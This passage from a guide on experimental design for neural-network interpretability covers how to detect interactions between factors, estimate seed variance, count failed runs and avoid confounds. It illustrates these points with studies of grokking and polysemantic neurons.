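Measuring an interaction with the same precision therefore takes four times as many runs. Not all published interactions use this scale. Sengupta's contrasts are half the difference between differences, so a contrast of 0.012 means that one change alters another's benefit by 0.024.

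Kahan and colleagues warn that most trials designed to test two treatments efficiently are too small to detect interactions unless they are very large, so a large p-value from such a trial is not evidence that there is no interaction. When we are looking for a joint cause, we are mainly testing for an interaction, so we should choose the number of seeds needed to detect one. If the standard deviation in our example were 10 points at every width, the interaction would have a standard error of 6.3, and five seeds per cell could easily miss an interaction of 10 points.

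We should estimate seed variance from repeated runs. Sengupta first estimated it from the spread of the effects in a single set of runs, assuming that most of the changes did nothing. This gave a standard deviation of about 0.020, but repeated runs gave 0.0036. The first estimate was too high because many of the changes had real effects, and it hid the benefit of one of the five changes.

The analysis also needs to include failed runs, because leaving them out can reverse a comparison. Manir and Rupa report an average delay before generalisation of 72,000 steps for networks with two layers and 33,333 for networks with eight, but these averages leave out one failed run of five at two layers and two of five at eight. If we count failures as longer than any observed delay, the median is 32,000 steps at two layers and 48,000 at eight.

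### When a factor changes more than its name suggests

Sengupta's largest improvement came from expert layers, which use only some of their parameters on each input. These layers tripled the total number of parameters but kept the number of active ones about the same. As Sengupta acknowledges, the improvement could therefore come from the way the layers select parameters or from the extra capacity.

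Manir and Rupa encountered a similar problem when they compared transformers with simpler feed-forward networks. In their first comparison, the transformers took 2.18 times as long to generalise after memorising the training set. The ratio was 1.11 with different training settings, and 1.90 after they tuned weight decay for each architecture. They treat the last figure as definitive. But they always trained the transformers with AdamW and the other networks with SGD, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of the optimiser.

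The last ratio is also uncertain because the delay varies between seeds. The average delays were 50,800 and 26,800 steps, a difference of 24,000 with a standard error of about 17,600. In an earlier test of the same settings with three seeds, the transformers were slightly faster. Modular multiplication showed a gap in the same direction, but it was also small compared with the variation between seeds. These results are weak evidence that architecture affects the delay.

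### Common false conclusions

| Conclusion | Observation that exposes the mistake |
|---|---|
| Neurons were scarce, because widening reduced the mixing | The mixing continues to fall at widths where neurons already outnumber features |
| Capacity was not involved, because there were spare neurons | Adding input dimensions, with the same number of neurons, removes the mixing |
| The new optimiser separates the features | The network has dropped some of the features |
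| Data was not involved, because more examples changed nothing | Scrambling the correlations changes which features share neurons |
| The structure needs a large model | A smaller model develops it when trained to the same loss |
| The optimiser has no effect, because its main effect is zero | It increases mixing at one width and reduces it at another |
| Width and optimiser do not interact, because the test was not significant | The confidence interval includes an interaction large enough to matter |

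To catch dropped features, we should record the loss and the number of represented features in every cell.

### What to report when the tests disagree

First, we should check whether the tests measure the same thing. If widening the layer removes the sharing, and scrambling the data changes only which features share, the results don't conflict.

When test results really do conflict, we need to report them more carefully. Suppose a hand-built solution shows that the network had enough neurons, but widening the network reduces the mixing and no optimiser we try does. The extra neurons may make the better solution easier to find, as extra output dimensions might have done for the language models of Godey and Artzi. We could test this by starting networks of the original width close to the hand-built solution. Until then, we should report that the network had room for a better solution and that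 we don't know why training missed it.

Kahan and colleagues distinguish analysis "at the margins", which averages over the other factors, from analysis "inside the table", which compares individual cells. They advise against using a significance test for interaction to choose between them, because this can bias the results. A report on a network should give the result for every cell, the size of each interaction with a confidence interval, and the number of failed runs. It should also separate the predictions we wrote down beforehand from the explanations we thought of later.

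Tests without a clear result belong in the report too. Song and Ye checked whether their explanation of grokking held for other initialisation scales and network depths. Only five comparisons for initialisation and two for depth gave usable results, so they called both tests inconclusive. If they had left these tests out, readers might have assumed the explanation held in every setting tested.

### When there is only one large model

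If we can't retrain the model, we can still carry out the first three steps, provided its developers published checkpoints. We can also change the model's activations directly. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1B, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* removed 20 directions associated with word identity, which reduced the gap in similarity between the same-word and same-meaning conditions by 37% to 51%. Removing 50 directions reversed the gap. This kind of test shows what the measured overlap depends on in the trained model, but not whether a wider model would have had less overlap.

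Training a copy of the model further takes less compute than starting again, but the results can mislead. If mixed neurons separate under a new optimiser, with no rise in loss and no missing features, the model had enough capacity for a less mixed solution. If they remain mixed, the model may have too few neurons, or the old arrangement may be hard to leave even for an optimiser that would never have produced it from scratch.

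Smaller models trained with the same recipe can provide the missing contrasts. We could run the 60-run design on them, work out how much mixing each explanation predicts for the large model, and then measure how much mixing the large model has.

Without such models, the report should describe the structure, state which explanations the evidence has made less likely, and name the experiment that would distinguish between the rest with the fewest resources. For example, it could read: "Shared word forms account for part of the overlap. Too few neurons or chance collisions could explain the rest, and we could distinguish between them by training smaller models at several widths."
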